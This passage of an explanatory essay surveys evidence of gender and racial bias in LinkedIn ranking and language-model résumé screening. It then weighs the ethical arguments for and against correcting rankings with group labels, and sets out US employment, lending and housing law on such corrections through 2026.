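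Some women also changed their wording. Rosseinsky reports in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn* that Megan Cornish's views rose 399% after she changed her gender setting and used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile and some old posts in a more assertive style. A woman Davis calls Michelle wrote more directly while posting as Michael and concluded that the system favored writing styles associated with men. She may be right, since style can be a proxy for gender, but she changed her name and style together, so her trial can't separate their effects.

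A better test would change the gender setting on a random half of a large group of accounts and compare the two halves over the same weeks. None of the reported trials were run this way, and the LinkedIn statements quoted in these articles give no figures from the company's own tests. A petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, asks for an independent audit. Behzad and colleagues carried out such an audit of LinkedIn's recruiter search.

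### Language models that screen résumés

Researchers studying language models can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name, a controlled comparison that LinkedIn's members could not run. The results matter for hiring search, where LinkedIn already uses a small language model to score people.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. They made four pairs of candidates for each advertisement, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and decided whether to give each candidate a phone screen.

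The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, returned a yes for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. In an earlier field experiment with real employers, the gap was 1.6 points. The 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Seven of these gaps were significant at the 1% level. In a similar comparison for gender, which covered 13 of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other 12 favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points. One of the newest models, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

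Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage reversed the bias. That explanation would fit the results, but the study included only one older-generation model. It also used only one prompt and asked for yes-or-no decisions about one candidate at a time rather than rankings.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models rate candidates, make yes-or-no decisions and rank candidates in groups of four, in hiring, lending and medical triage. Only the names signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, any ranking penalty for Black names was at most about .05 of a place. The candidate listed first in the prompt gained .11 of a place, which is at least comparable to any demographic effect.

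When the four profiles were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them as tied and, when asked, nearly always identified the task as a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on groups that mixed strong and weak profiles. The study used only 12 base profiles per field, so the result may not hold for more varied résumés.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a bias towards men, the opposite of the bias in Gao and colleagues' newer models. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher in all ten combinations of model and role. A DeepSeek model gave men higher salary estimates in this study, whereas a DeepSeek model favoured women for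 phone screens in Gao and colleagues' study. The two may be different versions, but a model could also favour one sex for interviews and the other for pay.

Earlier studies cited by Keita and colleagues also conflict. An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates once they added realistic context to the prompts. A platform therefore can't assume which group its model disadvantages, or that a different model will disadvantage the same group.

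Keita and colleagues changed more than names. The female versions had "Mrs." or "Ms.", female pronouns and descriptions such as "empathetic" or "people manager", while the male versions had words such as "decisive" or "technical lead". A recruiter could reasonably read "technical lead" as information about someone's past work, so the gap may not be entirely a response to sex. In a further test on 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in four of the eight. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, so an employer that hid them would still leave the rest in place.

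## Ethical arguments for and against using group data

Much of the influence of sex on a ranking remains even when the ranker has no data on sex, so a platform that wants to remove a disparity may have to use group labels. Whether that is justified depends on the reason. In the example list of six men and four women, DetGreedy placed a woman who scores .87 above a man who scores .90. Someone might defend this with any of three arguments. The repair argument is that the model underrates women and she is as good as he is. The injustice argument is that both scores are accurate, but hers is lower because of unfair treatment earlier in her life. The diversity argument is that recruiters should see both men and women near the top. People often fail to distinguish these arguments, but they rest on different facts and can justify different rankings.

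### Repairing a score that is too low

The repair argument is that using group data makes rankings more accurate, so it should persuade even a recruiter who only wants the best candidate. It holds only if the model underrates a group and the platform knows roughly by how much. Evidence that men and women with the same score do equally well in the job would refute it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018) analyzes when a simple correction improves the quality of the candidates selected. The correction is the Rooney Rule, which began as a 2002 policy of the US National Football League requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head coaching job. Amazon, Facebook and other companies later adopted versions of it. Supporters think the rule offsets bias. Critics reply that an all-male or all-white shortlist may contain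 the strongest applicants, especially when few women or minority candidates applied.

In the model, a committee chooses two finalists from a large pool that has α women for every man, where α is at most 1. Applicants' true potential follows the same power-law distribution in both groups, in which most people are ordinary and a few are far better. The smaller the parameter δ is, the more extreme those few are. The committee judges men correctly but divides each woman's potential by a bias factor β.

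Suppose first that the bias is so strong that the committee never chooses a woman unless it has to. Without the rule, it picks the two best men. With the rule, it picks the best man and the best woman, so the question is whether the best woman is better than the second-best man. On average she is when

α > (δ / (1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

If δ is 1, the threshold is 1/4. With 100 men and 25 women, the second-best man and the best woman are each expected to have half the best man's potential. With more than 25 women, reserving a place raises the expected quality of the finalists. If δ is 0.1, about 7 women per 100 men are enough, because the best person in a small group can easily be better than the second-best person in a large one.

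When the bias is weaker, the committee chooses some women unprompted, and some of its all-male shortlists are correct. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any given α and δ, the rule helps only if the bias exceeds some level, and for some values no bias is large enough. Solving their condition with δ at 1 gives these levels:

| Women per 100 men | The reserved place raises expected quality if the committee values women at less than |
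|---|---|
| 100 | 54% of their true potential |
| 50 | 35% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 25 or fewer | No level of bias is enough |

These are large biases. Suppose instead that there are equal numbers of men and women, and the committee underrates each woman's potential by only a sixth. When the rule changes a shortlist of two, the woman it adds is actually better than the man she replaces 28% of the time. With a shortlist of five, the figure is 56%, because an all-male list of five is much stronger evidence of bias than an all-male list of two. The rule's effect also depends on how potential is distributed. If potential has an upper limit, the groups are equal in size and the pool is large enough, the rule helps under any bias that stops the best women from being rated as highly as the best men.

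A reserved place can improve a selection, but showing that the committee is biased does not prove that it will. The result also depends on how many places are reserved. According to *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022), later work on the same model found that when bias affects a single group, reserving some minimum number of places for that group makes the selection nearly the best possible.

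Kleinberg and Raghavan also show how to estimate bias from past decisions. Suppose a firm has hired 100 people, each from a pool with equal numbers of men and women, and 20 of those hired were women. Their formula implies that the firm values women at 50% of their true potential if δ is 1, and at 71% if δ is 3. In either case, reserving one of two finalist places for a woman would help, but any woman this brought in would be only 5% or 3% better, on average, than the man she replaced. The estimate also depends on men and women in the pool being equally able. If they are not, a firm with a different bias, or none, could have the same hiring record.

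Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives an example in which that assumption fails. A job attracts 500 men and 500 women. Past sexism has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men are qualified and only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges 90% of qualified people and 90% of unqualified people correctly, whatever their sex. It labels 194 men and 66 women as qualified, but only 27% of those women are, compared with 84% of those men. Adjusting for accuracy would therefore make it harder for women to pass. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires this, and his reasons go beyond accuracy. Most of the rejected men were unqualified, and the change would reduce the chances of the qualified women.

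A gap in ratings between groups can also come from the choice of criteria. The philosopher Gunnemyr discusses a tool that estimates an evaluator's bias from past ratings and adjusts later ones. In his example, a recruiter has rated three men and three women. If education, social skills and experience count equally, the women average 5.7 and the men 4.7. But the recruiter ignores experience, believing it irrelevant to the job, so the men average 5.7 and the women 5.3. The tool would find a bias against women and raise their scores in the next search, even though the recruiter would also have ignored experience if the men had had more of it. The right response is to decide whether experience matters for the job, which cannot be determined from group labels.

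### Offsetting earlier injustice

The repair argument doesn't apply when the scores are accurate. Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) that accurate scores can still be a moral problem. Better measurement can fix performance reviews by sexist managers, but it can't remedy the weak skills someone has after years in an underfunded school.

Hellman argues that everyone has a reason not to compound an earlier injustice. A person compounds an injustice by treating it, or its direct effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim even worse off. For example, a life insurer compounds an injustice if it charges a woman more because her partner's abuse makes her more likely to die during the policy. So does an employer who rejects a candidate for lacking skills that her unfairly funded school did not teach. The employer did not create the school system, but it chose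 the hiring criteria and how much weight to give them.

This reason can be outweighed, and Hellman accepts that in hiring it may help only candidates who are slightly behind their competitors. The woman who scores .87 would qualify if the .03 gap came from unfair treatment. An employer can rarely prove this, but Hellman thinks that the best available evidence is enough and that the reason gets stronger as the injustice becomes more likely.

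Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, thinks the insurance case seems wrong for a reason that does not apply to hiring. The insurer uses the abuse itself to set a price, which suggests that it finds the abuse acceptable. An employer who wants skilled staff is not using an injustice, because skills would be just as useful in a fair society. Eidelson isolates the point with the example of a prisoner who is refused early release after a personality test shows a tendency to violence caused by childhood abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner the same as it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

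If Eidelson is right, Hellman's argument applies to few of the features in a hiring ranker, because most would predict performance even without past injustice. Hellman has replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a simpler explanation of Hellman's examples, a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off. That duty would cover Aliyah whatever the employer's reasons for rejecting her.

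Eidelson would base the case for correction on its future effects. When a visible group is mostly on the losing side of a society's inequalities, a problem he calls patterned inequality, employers use group membership to guess who is skilled. People in the group then have less reason to invest in skills, which makes the guess more accurate. Where the group is also socially isolated, as Black Americans often are, one person's setback hurts the prospects of friends and relatives. Selecting the best candidates, even with perfect accuracy, keeps the pattern going. Eidelson's argument would hold even if no wrongdoing had caused it.

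The two arguments support using group labels to different degrees. Hellman is concerned with what happened to a particular person, and a label is only rough evidence of that. Aliyah's white classmates went to the same bad school and have the same complaint, but a correction by race would not help them. Taking account of schooling directly would serve Hellman's purpose better. Labels fit Eidelson's argument more closely, since he wants to change a pattern between groups. His argument would favour moving up a wealthy, recent African immigrant to the United States who has suffered little racism there, although she has no injustice to offset.

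Eidelson's argument also depends on the correction working. He gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending criteria so that more Black applicants get mortgages, but many then default and end up worse off than if they had never borrowed. In that case his argument would favour the stricter criteria. In hiring, the argument would not hold if women moved up the list but got no more interviews, or got jobs in which they were set up to fail. LinkedIn's published results from 2018 are not detailed enough to show whether either of these happened.

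A correction may also fail to address the source of the inequality. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that equalising reoffending risk scores by race is at best superficial, because all prediction projects past inequality into the future. The same could be true of a ranker that predicts hiring success, although a place in a hiring list, unlike a risk score, can lead to the experience a candidate lacks.

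### Valuing a diverse result

The diversity argument treats a mixed list as good in itself, or good because of its effect on the people who see it. It is easy to apply because it does not require anyone to have been underrated or wronged, but it provides no basis for choosing a particular target, such as 40% women. It also supports moving men up in a search for nurses as readily as moving women up in a search for engineers. DetGreedy, which sets a floor and a ceiling for every group, suits this argument better than FA\*IR, which protects only one group.

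If diversity is valuable for its effects, evidence can refute the argument for it. For example, an employer might claim that mixed teams make better decisions, and a study of its own teams could show otherwise. The make-up of the list also has to produce the benefit. If diversity matters because of how colleagues work together, a mixed list helps only through its effect on many hires, since a recruiter may hire only one accountant from a list of ten. Evidence about effects can't refute someone who values a mixed list for its own sake, but they have to explain why that value justifies disadvantaging the people who move down.

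### Whether to sort people by sex or race at all

The most fundamental objection, which legal scholars call the anti-classification view, is that people should not be sorted by race or sex, whatever the purpose. In its strongest form, the argument is that people do not choose their race or sex and that neither shows what an individual can do, so letting either affect someone's place in a ranking treats that person as a specimen of a group. A good purpose does not change this, and people who sorted others by race in the past often claimed to have one. A flat ban protects everyone without requiring them to trust the motives of whoever does the sorting.

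The main reply comes from the anti-subordination view, according to which discrimination is wrong because it keeps some groups below others. On this view, a rule that pushes a disadvantaged group down differs morally from one that lifts it up, even if both use the same labels. Both views condemn racially segregated schools, which classified children by race and marked Black children as inferior, but they disagree about measures such as re-ranking. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, finds a third position among the American judges whose votes decided close cases on race. They were mainly concerned about social divisiveness, which led them to uphold some race-conscious measures and restrict others.

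Part of this dispute is the factual question of whether adjusting scores by group makes them more accurate. Suppose an audit showed that a model takes .035 off every woman's score. Someone who opposes classifying people by group because people should be judged on ability ought to accept adding .035 back, since this would judge each woman more accurately. In practice, the audit would find an average. Some women would have lost .06 and others nothing, so adding .035 to every score still treats each woman as the average woman. That may or may not be more accurate overall than leaving the scores alone.

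If the scores are accurate and the gap comes from unequal schooling, the same person has no reason to accept a correction, but a supporter of the anti-subordination view does if it would reduce the inequality. The two could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether equal treatment of individuals matters more than ending a group's disadvantage. Someone who objects to any use of group labels would also reject the correction in the first case, whatever an audit found.

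### The displaced candidate

DetGreedy moves the man who scores .90 from fourth place to sixth, which reduces his expected attention by 17%. He may never have discriminated against anyone and may have had a harder start in life than the women who pass him. The man who scores .95 may have gained just as much from past discrimination, yet he keeps first place. Lippert-Rasmussen makes the related point in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* that group averages hide the differences within each group, even though justice is owed to individuals. Eidelson accepts that a measure aimed at group inequality will not help some people who are just as badly off as those it does help.

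If the correction repairs a bias in the model, there is a good reply to the man who objects to losing fourth place. He ranked fourth only because the model underrated the people behind him, so the correction removes an advantage he should not have had. This reply depends on an accurate estimate of the bias. If the platform overestimates the bias, some of the men who move down deserved their places.

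The reply is weaker when the scores are accurate. The argument that nobody owns a place in a ranking, and that an employer may choose criteria to suit its purposes, would also rule out a complaint from a woman whom a biased ranker had pushed down. It is more convincing to argue that leaving the list alone also harms people who have already been treated unfairly, and that losing two places is a modest loss if it reduces that harm. This justifies small changes more easily than large ones, and it does not remove the man's complaint. Hellman suggests that insurers could spread the cost of fairer prices over all their customers, but a re-ranker cannot spread the loss, which falls on whoever is just above the next candidate it needs to move up.

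### Stigma, crude categories and misuse

Corrections can also hurt the people they are meant to help. A recruiter who knows a platform moves women up may assume any woman near the top is there because of her sex. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the related worry that a reserved place may lead firms to consider weaker candidates, which would undermine efforts to remove stereotypes.

Whether a correction reinforces stereotypes is largely a question of fact, and the answer depends on the size of the correction. If a platform only undoes an underrating, the women it moves up should do as well as the men around them, and recruiters who notice this have less reason to discount them. If it goes further, some will do worse and the stereotype will seem confirmed. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) models a hiring panel that, after each round, sees the true combined quality of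 the people it chose, compares this with its own estimate, and updates its beliefs. Real recruiters get slower and noisier feedback and never find out how good the people they passed over would have been.

Group labels are also crude. A system with two genders and a handful of races must assign everyone to one of these categories, including people who fit none of them, and then treat everyone in a category alike. Using the categories in more decisions may also make them seem more natural than they are. The best reply is Eidelson's account of stereotypes, in which employers already sort people by visible traits and have reason to continue as long as those traits predict opportunity. Not recording categories does not stop this sorting and leaves the platform unable to detect it.

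The last objection concerns the power that group data gives whoever holds it. A platform that knows who belongs to which group can lower a group's rankings as easily as raise them, and a new owner, a government or a thief might use the records for something much more harmful than ranking. Everyone whose label is stored bears this risk, including people who gain nothing from the correction. The reply is that nobody can check a ranker for bias against a group without some information about who is in it. How likely misuse is and how much safeguards reduce it are factual questions, but whether people should be able to refuse to have their group recorded, even when the record would be safe and useful, is a question of values.

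### How the arguments apply to the three uses

Measuring disparities is the easiest use of group data to defend. It changes nobody's rank, so it displaces no candidate and gives recruiters no reason to doubt the women at the top. It is also compatible with most forms of the anti-classification view, because someone who wants people to be judged on ability has a reason to find out whether a ranker does that. The objections about privacy and crude categories still apply, but a platform can reduce both problems by measuring a sample and keeping the labels out of the ranking system. Resolving most of the factual disputes above also requires measurement.

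Using labels to build a model is harder to defend. Candidates with identical records get identical scores, which answers part of the anti-classification objection. But the new model still moves some people down, and engineers chose it partly for its effect on each group. Hellman recommends looking for features that predict performance equally well with less effect on disadvantaged groups, which is a strong option when such features exist. For instance, engineers might use labels to discover that the ranker scores candidates with employment gaps inaccurately. The platform could then ask candidates to explain gaps, which would help fathers who took parental leave as well as mothers. Without such features, training the model to close the gap between groups can make it reward irrelevant traits, such as long hair in the simulation by Lipton and colleagues.

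Using group data at ranking time is the hardest use to defend, because every objection applies in full. Each person needs a group label, and the label helps decide who moves up or down. But this use can be more precise than a group-blind correction. It can raise the underrated women themselves, while a group-blind correction may raise anyone who shares their hobbies. Ruling it out would lose that precision, so someone who does not regard classification as wrong in itself could reasonably prefer it to a group-blind substitute.

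### Conditions for use

Although these arguments disagree, together they suggest four conditions for ranking-time use.

The platform should first demonstrate a disparity and identify its source. A disparity caused by a choice of criteria, like the one Gunnemyr's recruiter made, calls for a different response from one caused by biased scores or unequal schooling. The diversity argument alone does not meet this condition, since it does not depend on the source of a disparity. People who find that argument sufficient will think the condition too strict. Supporters of the anti-subordination view may also object, because the delay harms the disadvantaged group while the platform looks for proof.

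Using people's own group labels to place them in a ranking should also require that no adequate alternative exists. For example, if the training data are biased, better data may solve the problem for everyone. An alternative is adequate only if it helps the people whom the disparity harms, so a group-blind correction that lowers the strongest woman's rank would not qualify.

The correction should be the smallest that works. This limits the displaced candidate's loss and makes the correction less likely to overshoot and create the stigma it was meant to reduce. Sometimes advice may be enough. Gunnemyr prefers telling evaluators that their ratings look biased and letting them make the final decision, rather than changing the ratings automatically, because this interferes less with their freedom. Advice suits a committee scoring six applicants better than a search engine handling thousands of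 queries, where a person cannot review each list.

Finally, the correction should have a review and an end date. The repair argument no longer applies once the model stops underrating the group. If retraining fixes the underrating but the platform keeps an old bonus of .035, the bonus introduces a new bias. Eidelson's argument applies until the pattern of inequality fades, which may take decades, so the review would need to check whether the correction is reducing that inequality. At the end date, the correction should lapse unless the platform justifies it again with new measurements.

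## United States law on using protected attributes in ranking

An employer could meet all four of these conditions and still break the law. The main federal statute on hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts developed its rules in disputes over firefighters' exams and factory training places, so lawyers have to apply them to rankers by analogy.

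Suppose an employer runs the search that returned six men and four women, re-ranks the results with DetGreedy, and interviews the top five. The woman who scores .87 gets the last interview. The man who scores .90 drops from fourth to sixth, does not get an interview, and sues.

### Whether re-ranking is disparate treatment

Title VII forbids employers from refusing to hire someone because of sex. It also forbids classifying applicants by sex in a way that tends to deprive them of opportunities, so losing an interview this way could support a claim.

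The employer's good motive would not help much. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had given firefighters an exam for promotion. All ten people eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white, as were seven of the nine eligible to become captains. The city threw out the results because it feared that the test discriminated against minority firefighters. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) applies the same reasoning to algorithms, since the person who instructs a computer to follow a rule about race or sex has a motive even though the computer does not.

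To test whether someone lost a job because of that rule, Bent suggests switching the rule off, rerunning the program and comparing the results. This is especially easy with DetGreedy, because the original order exists before re-ranking starts. The employer's records would show that the man was ranked fourth before re-ranking and sixth after it. However, a rejected candidate usually cannot get those records until a lawsuit is under way.

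Some federal courts used to require extra evidence from plaintiffs in majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued the Ohio Department of Youth Services after it gave a job she wanted to a lesbian colleague and her old job to a gay man. The appeals court required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that this employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. The man in the example therefore faces the same standard of proof as a woman would.

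### The ban on adjusting test scores

Section 703(l) of Title VII could rule out the re-ranker regardless of the employer's justification. It bans adjusting the scores of "employment related tests" by race or sex, using different cut-offs for them, or otherwise altering their results. Congress added the section in 1991 to stop race-norming, which converts each test score into a percentile within the person's own racial group. The Department of Labor had been doing this with a general aptitude test it used to refer people to jobs. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd.

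Legal scholars disagree about whether a ranker is a test. Bent argues that it isn't, because Congress used the broader phrase "employment practice" elsewhere in the statute and debated only ability tests when it passed this section. On his reading, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could require a 3.0 grade average from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants, since a grade average is not an employment test. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, also thinks a model built on historical data, such as résumés, might fall outside the section. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, are less hopeful, and compare separate cut-offs for each group with the practice Congress outlawed.

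Bent's argument is strongest for a ranker that uses only job titles and dates, and weaker if the score includes a coding exercise or graded interview answers. A judge might also think that any score predicting job performance functions as an aptitude test. A bonus of .035 for every woman would be the clearest violation. DetGreedy does not change the scores, but it does alter the results.

In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), a federal appeals court held that even a valid affirmative action plan must comply with section 703(l) of Title VII.

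### Defending the re-ranker as affirmative action

Bent considers voluntary affirmative action the most promising defence. It comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), an employer had reserved at least half the places on a training programme for Black workers, who held 1.83% of skilled craft jobs at the plant but made up 39% of the local labour force. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a county agency promoted Diane Joyce, who had scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75. The Court upheld both employers' actions.

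If an employer relies on such a plan, the plaintiff must prove that the plan is invalid. A valid plan addresses an obvious imbalance in a job that one group has traditionally dominated. It must not unnecessarily harm other workers or block their advancement. If it reserves a specific number of places, it must also be temporary, so that it corrects the imbalance without permanently maintaining a fixed mix.

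The man who drops two places can still apply for other jobs and has not been fired, so the harm to him is probably within the limit. The other requirements are harder to meet. An engineering firm that employs few women could cite the imbalance in its own workforce, but a platform that applies one rule to every search has no such imbalance to cite. DetGreedy also has no end date, so it holds every list to the target mix even after women have reached their expected share of the jobs.

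Bent proposes extending the defence to employers with no existing imbalance if tests show that an uncorrected algorithm would probably disadvantage a group. He relies partly on 1979 guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The guidelines allowed affirmative action in response to the likely effects of a practice that an employer was still considering.

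The EEOC rescinded those guidelines effective 6 July 2026. Employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence, according to the law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The change does not overturn *Weber* or *Johnson*, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes. However, Bent's extension has lost its best regulatory support, and an employer that relies on the original defence runs the risk that today's more conservative Supreme Court will reject it.

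### Correcting a ranking to avoid disparate impact

Under *Ricci*, an employer may also take a race-based step if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

A gap between groups is relatively easy to show. Under the EEOC's four-fifths rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests a disparity. In the original list, 25% of the women and 67% of the men reach the top five, so the women's rate is 38% of the men's. A similar gap across thousands of searches would be serious evidence of a disparity.

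The employer also has to consider whether it could have defended the uncorrected ranker. It would not be liable if the ranker was job-related and necessary for the business, unless it had refused an equally good alternative that did less harm to the group. Bent thinks most employers would fail to justify a correction at this step, because a model designed to predict good employees is arguably job-related by definition. The legal basis for correcting a model therefore gets weaker as its predictions improve.

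That argument is weaker for a ranker trained on recruiters' past choices, which may have little to do with performance. If an audit showed that the ranker underrated women, a repaired model would be the equally good alternative, and the employer would have much stronger evidence. But the employer might then have to explain why it was moving individual women up the list instead of repairing the model.

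The timing of an adjustment also matters. The Court in *Ricci* said that, before using a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair for everyone. A federal appeals court later distinguished procedures set in advance, which can count as affirmative action plans, from individual changes made after the results are known. A re-ranker has features of both, because the employer chooses the rule in advance but the program applies it to each list after everyone's scores are known.

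### Public bodies after *SFFA v. Harvard*

Public employers and state job agencies must also obey the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts apply strict scrutiny when government classifies people by race, so the classification must serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly tailored to it. The standard for classifications by sex is somewhat lower but still demanding.

In two older cases, the Supreme Court rejected policies that resemble common ranking corrections. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), it struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 points out of a possible 150, much like a fixed score bonus. In a 2007 case, it rejected a Seattle plan that used race as a tiebreaker when a school's racial mix was more than 10 percentage points from the district's. DetGreedy similarly keeps a list within a range around a target.

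In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. It objected that the universities' goals were too vague to measure, their racial categories were crude, helping some applicants hurt others because places were limited, and the programmes had no end date. A re-ranker has a measurable goal, but a numerical target makes it look like a quota. The other objections apply directly to re-rankers, especially if software guesses people's race.

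The Court still recognised a compelling interest in remedying specific discrimination that broke the law. Ho and Xiang had proposed a similar approach three years earlier, based on cases about government contracts. They argue that a public body may correct a disparity in proportion to its own responsibility for it. For example, if a state job agency could show that its past discrimination caused .02 of a .035 gap in scores between white and Black jobseekers, it could justify a correction of about .02.

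Kim doubts that this would work often. A statistical gap does not prove that the government discriminated on purpose, and few agencies would gather evidence of their own past wrongdoing, because that evidence could expose them to lawsuits. This approach also does not address bias from poor data or a badly chosen prediction target, which Kim considers the bigger risk.

### Which design steps count as discrimination

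Ho and Xiang believe that the law will probably treat most bias correction as affirmative action that needs special justification. Bent starts from a similar assumption about fairness rules built into hiring models. Kim disagrees with this starting point and thinks courts should first ask whether a particular step is discrimination at all, because many steps are not.

Kim relies partly on *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which a man complained that an employer had advertised a post nationally to attract diverse applicants and then hired a woman. The appeals court held that having to compete with a larger pool of qualified applicants was not a harm the law recognises. Similarly, if supervisors gave Black employees low ratings despite equal productivity, an employer that removed those ratings from its training data would be thinking about race, but white applicants have no right to keep an advantage that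 came from biased data.

Changing what a model predicts can also be lawful on this view. Kim describes a health care algorithm that used medical spending to estimate need. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients because less had been spent on their care. Predicting chronic conditions instead greatly reduced the gap and worked about as well, and no patient's race affected their own score.

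The most important disagreement is about causation. Bent would compare the corrected model with the original one. Kim replies that there is no single original model, because engineers choose among many reasonable datasets, features and methods. In one experiment Kim cites, removing a single person from the training data could change the prediction for someone else. A rejected candidate therefore cannot easily prove that a group-blind design would have selected him.

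This is a good argument about model-building, but it doesn't apply to DetGreedy, which starts from a finished list. Kim also accepts that selecting a fixed proportion of each group probably violates the law, but thinks other uses of race at ranking time could be lawful. Ho and Xiang give an example in which optional computer science courses predict job performance well for most applicants but poorly for minority applicants, some of whom avoided the courses because they felt unwelcome. A model that includes each applicant's race could weight the courses correctly for each group. Kim thinks there are strong arguments that such a model does not discriminate, while Ho and Xiang would expect a court to demand a justification.

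| Use of group labels | Bent; Ho and Xiang | Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a disparity | Low risk, and necessary for any later defence | Low risk |
| Repairing data or changing what the model predicts | Low risk for neutral changes made in advance (Bent) | Low risk |
| Training a model to close a gap between groups | Probably needs a special justification | Uncertain, and riskier if the aim is proportional results |
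| Letting a person's group change the weight of other features | Probably needs a special justification | Arguably lawful |
| Re-ranking to a target share | Needs a special justification, and may violate section 703(l) | Probably unlawful without a special justification |

Under both readings, therefore, measurement is the safest use and re-ranking to a target is the riskiest. Measurement still carries some risk, because an employer that finds a disparity and ignores it creates evidence for a future plaintiff. The readings differ mostly on using labels to train a model, which many vendors of hiring software say they do.

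Later events have supported both sides. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school that had replaced its admissions test with race-neutral criteria, partly to admit a more diverse class. That left in place a ruling for the school board, which fits Kim's reading. But Justice Department guidance issued in July 2025 for organisations that receive federal funds treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an organisation chooses them because they correlate with race or sex and intends to favour a group. The guidance also objects to requiring a minimum number of candidates from particular racial groups on an interview shortlist.

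The guidance does not bind courts, but it could undermine an approach that Bent thought might be safer than using race directly. His hypothetical model ignores each person's race but treats people from poor, mostly minority neighbourhoods like those from wealthy, mostly white ones.

### Lending and housing

Employers may generally ask applicants for their race and sex to monitor hiring, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgage lending is the main exception, since lenders have to request this information so that regulators can check for discrimination.

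Another exception allows a lender to test its own compliance by asking applicants about protected attributes. The lender must tell them that answering is optional, why it is asking, and that federal law forbids discrimination based on the answer. The regulation also shields the results of a qualifying self-test from regulators and plaintiffs, but only if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The test must produce information that the lender's loan files do not already contain, so a new analysis of old applications does not qualify.

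The self-test exception covers only the measurement of disparities. A separate provision generally forbids considering race or sex in any part of a credit decision, and Ho and Xiang conclude that setting different score thresholds for different racial groups would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender therefore has more freedom to find a disparity than to correct it with group labels. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. The proposal would not change the restriction on asking applicants about protected attributes or the self-test exception.

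The best-known correction that a government has required came from a housing case. The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022, after an earlier complaint by the federal housing department. It alleged that Facebook's tools for choosing who saw housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other traits, through both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta settled the same day, agreeing to drop one targeting tool and to build a system that narrows the gap between the people an advertiser wants to reach and the people who see the advertisement. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the correction would survive a challenge from someone it disadvantaged. Court oversight under the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026.

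### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to work towards removing them. The EEOC later began closing complaints based only on disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that guidelines on disparate-impact liability under Title VII are unconstitutional, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US federal*.

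Other changes would remove tools for measuring disparities. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which large employers count their workers by race and sex. It also plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, although the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) notes that such plans do not change existing law. Employers could still count their own staff, but they would lose a standard way to compare themselves with other employers, which matters for proving an imbalance under *Weber*.

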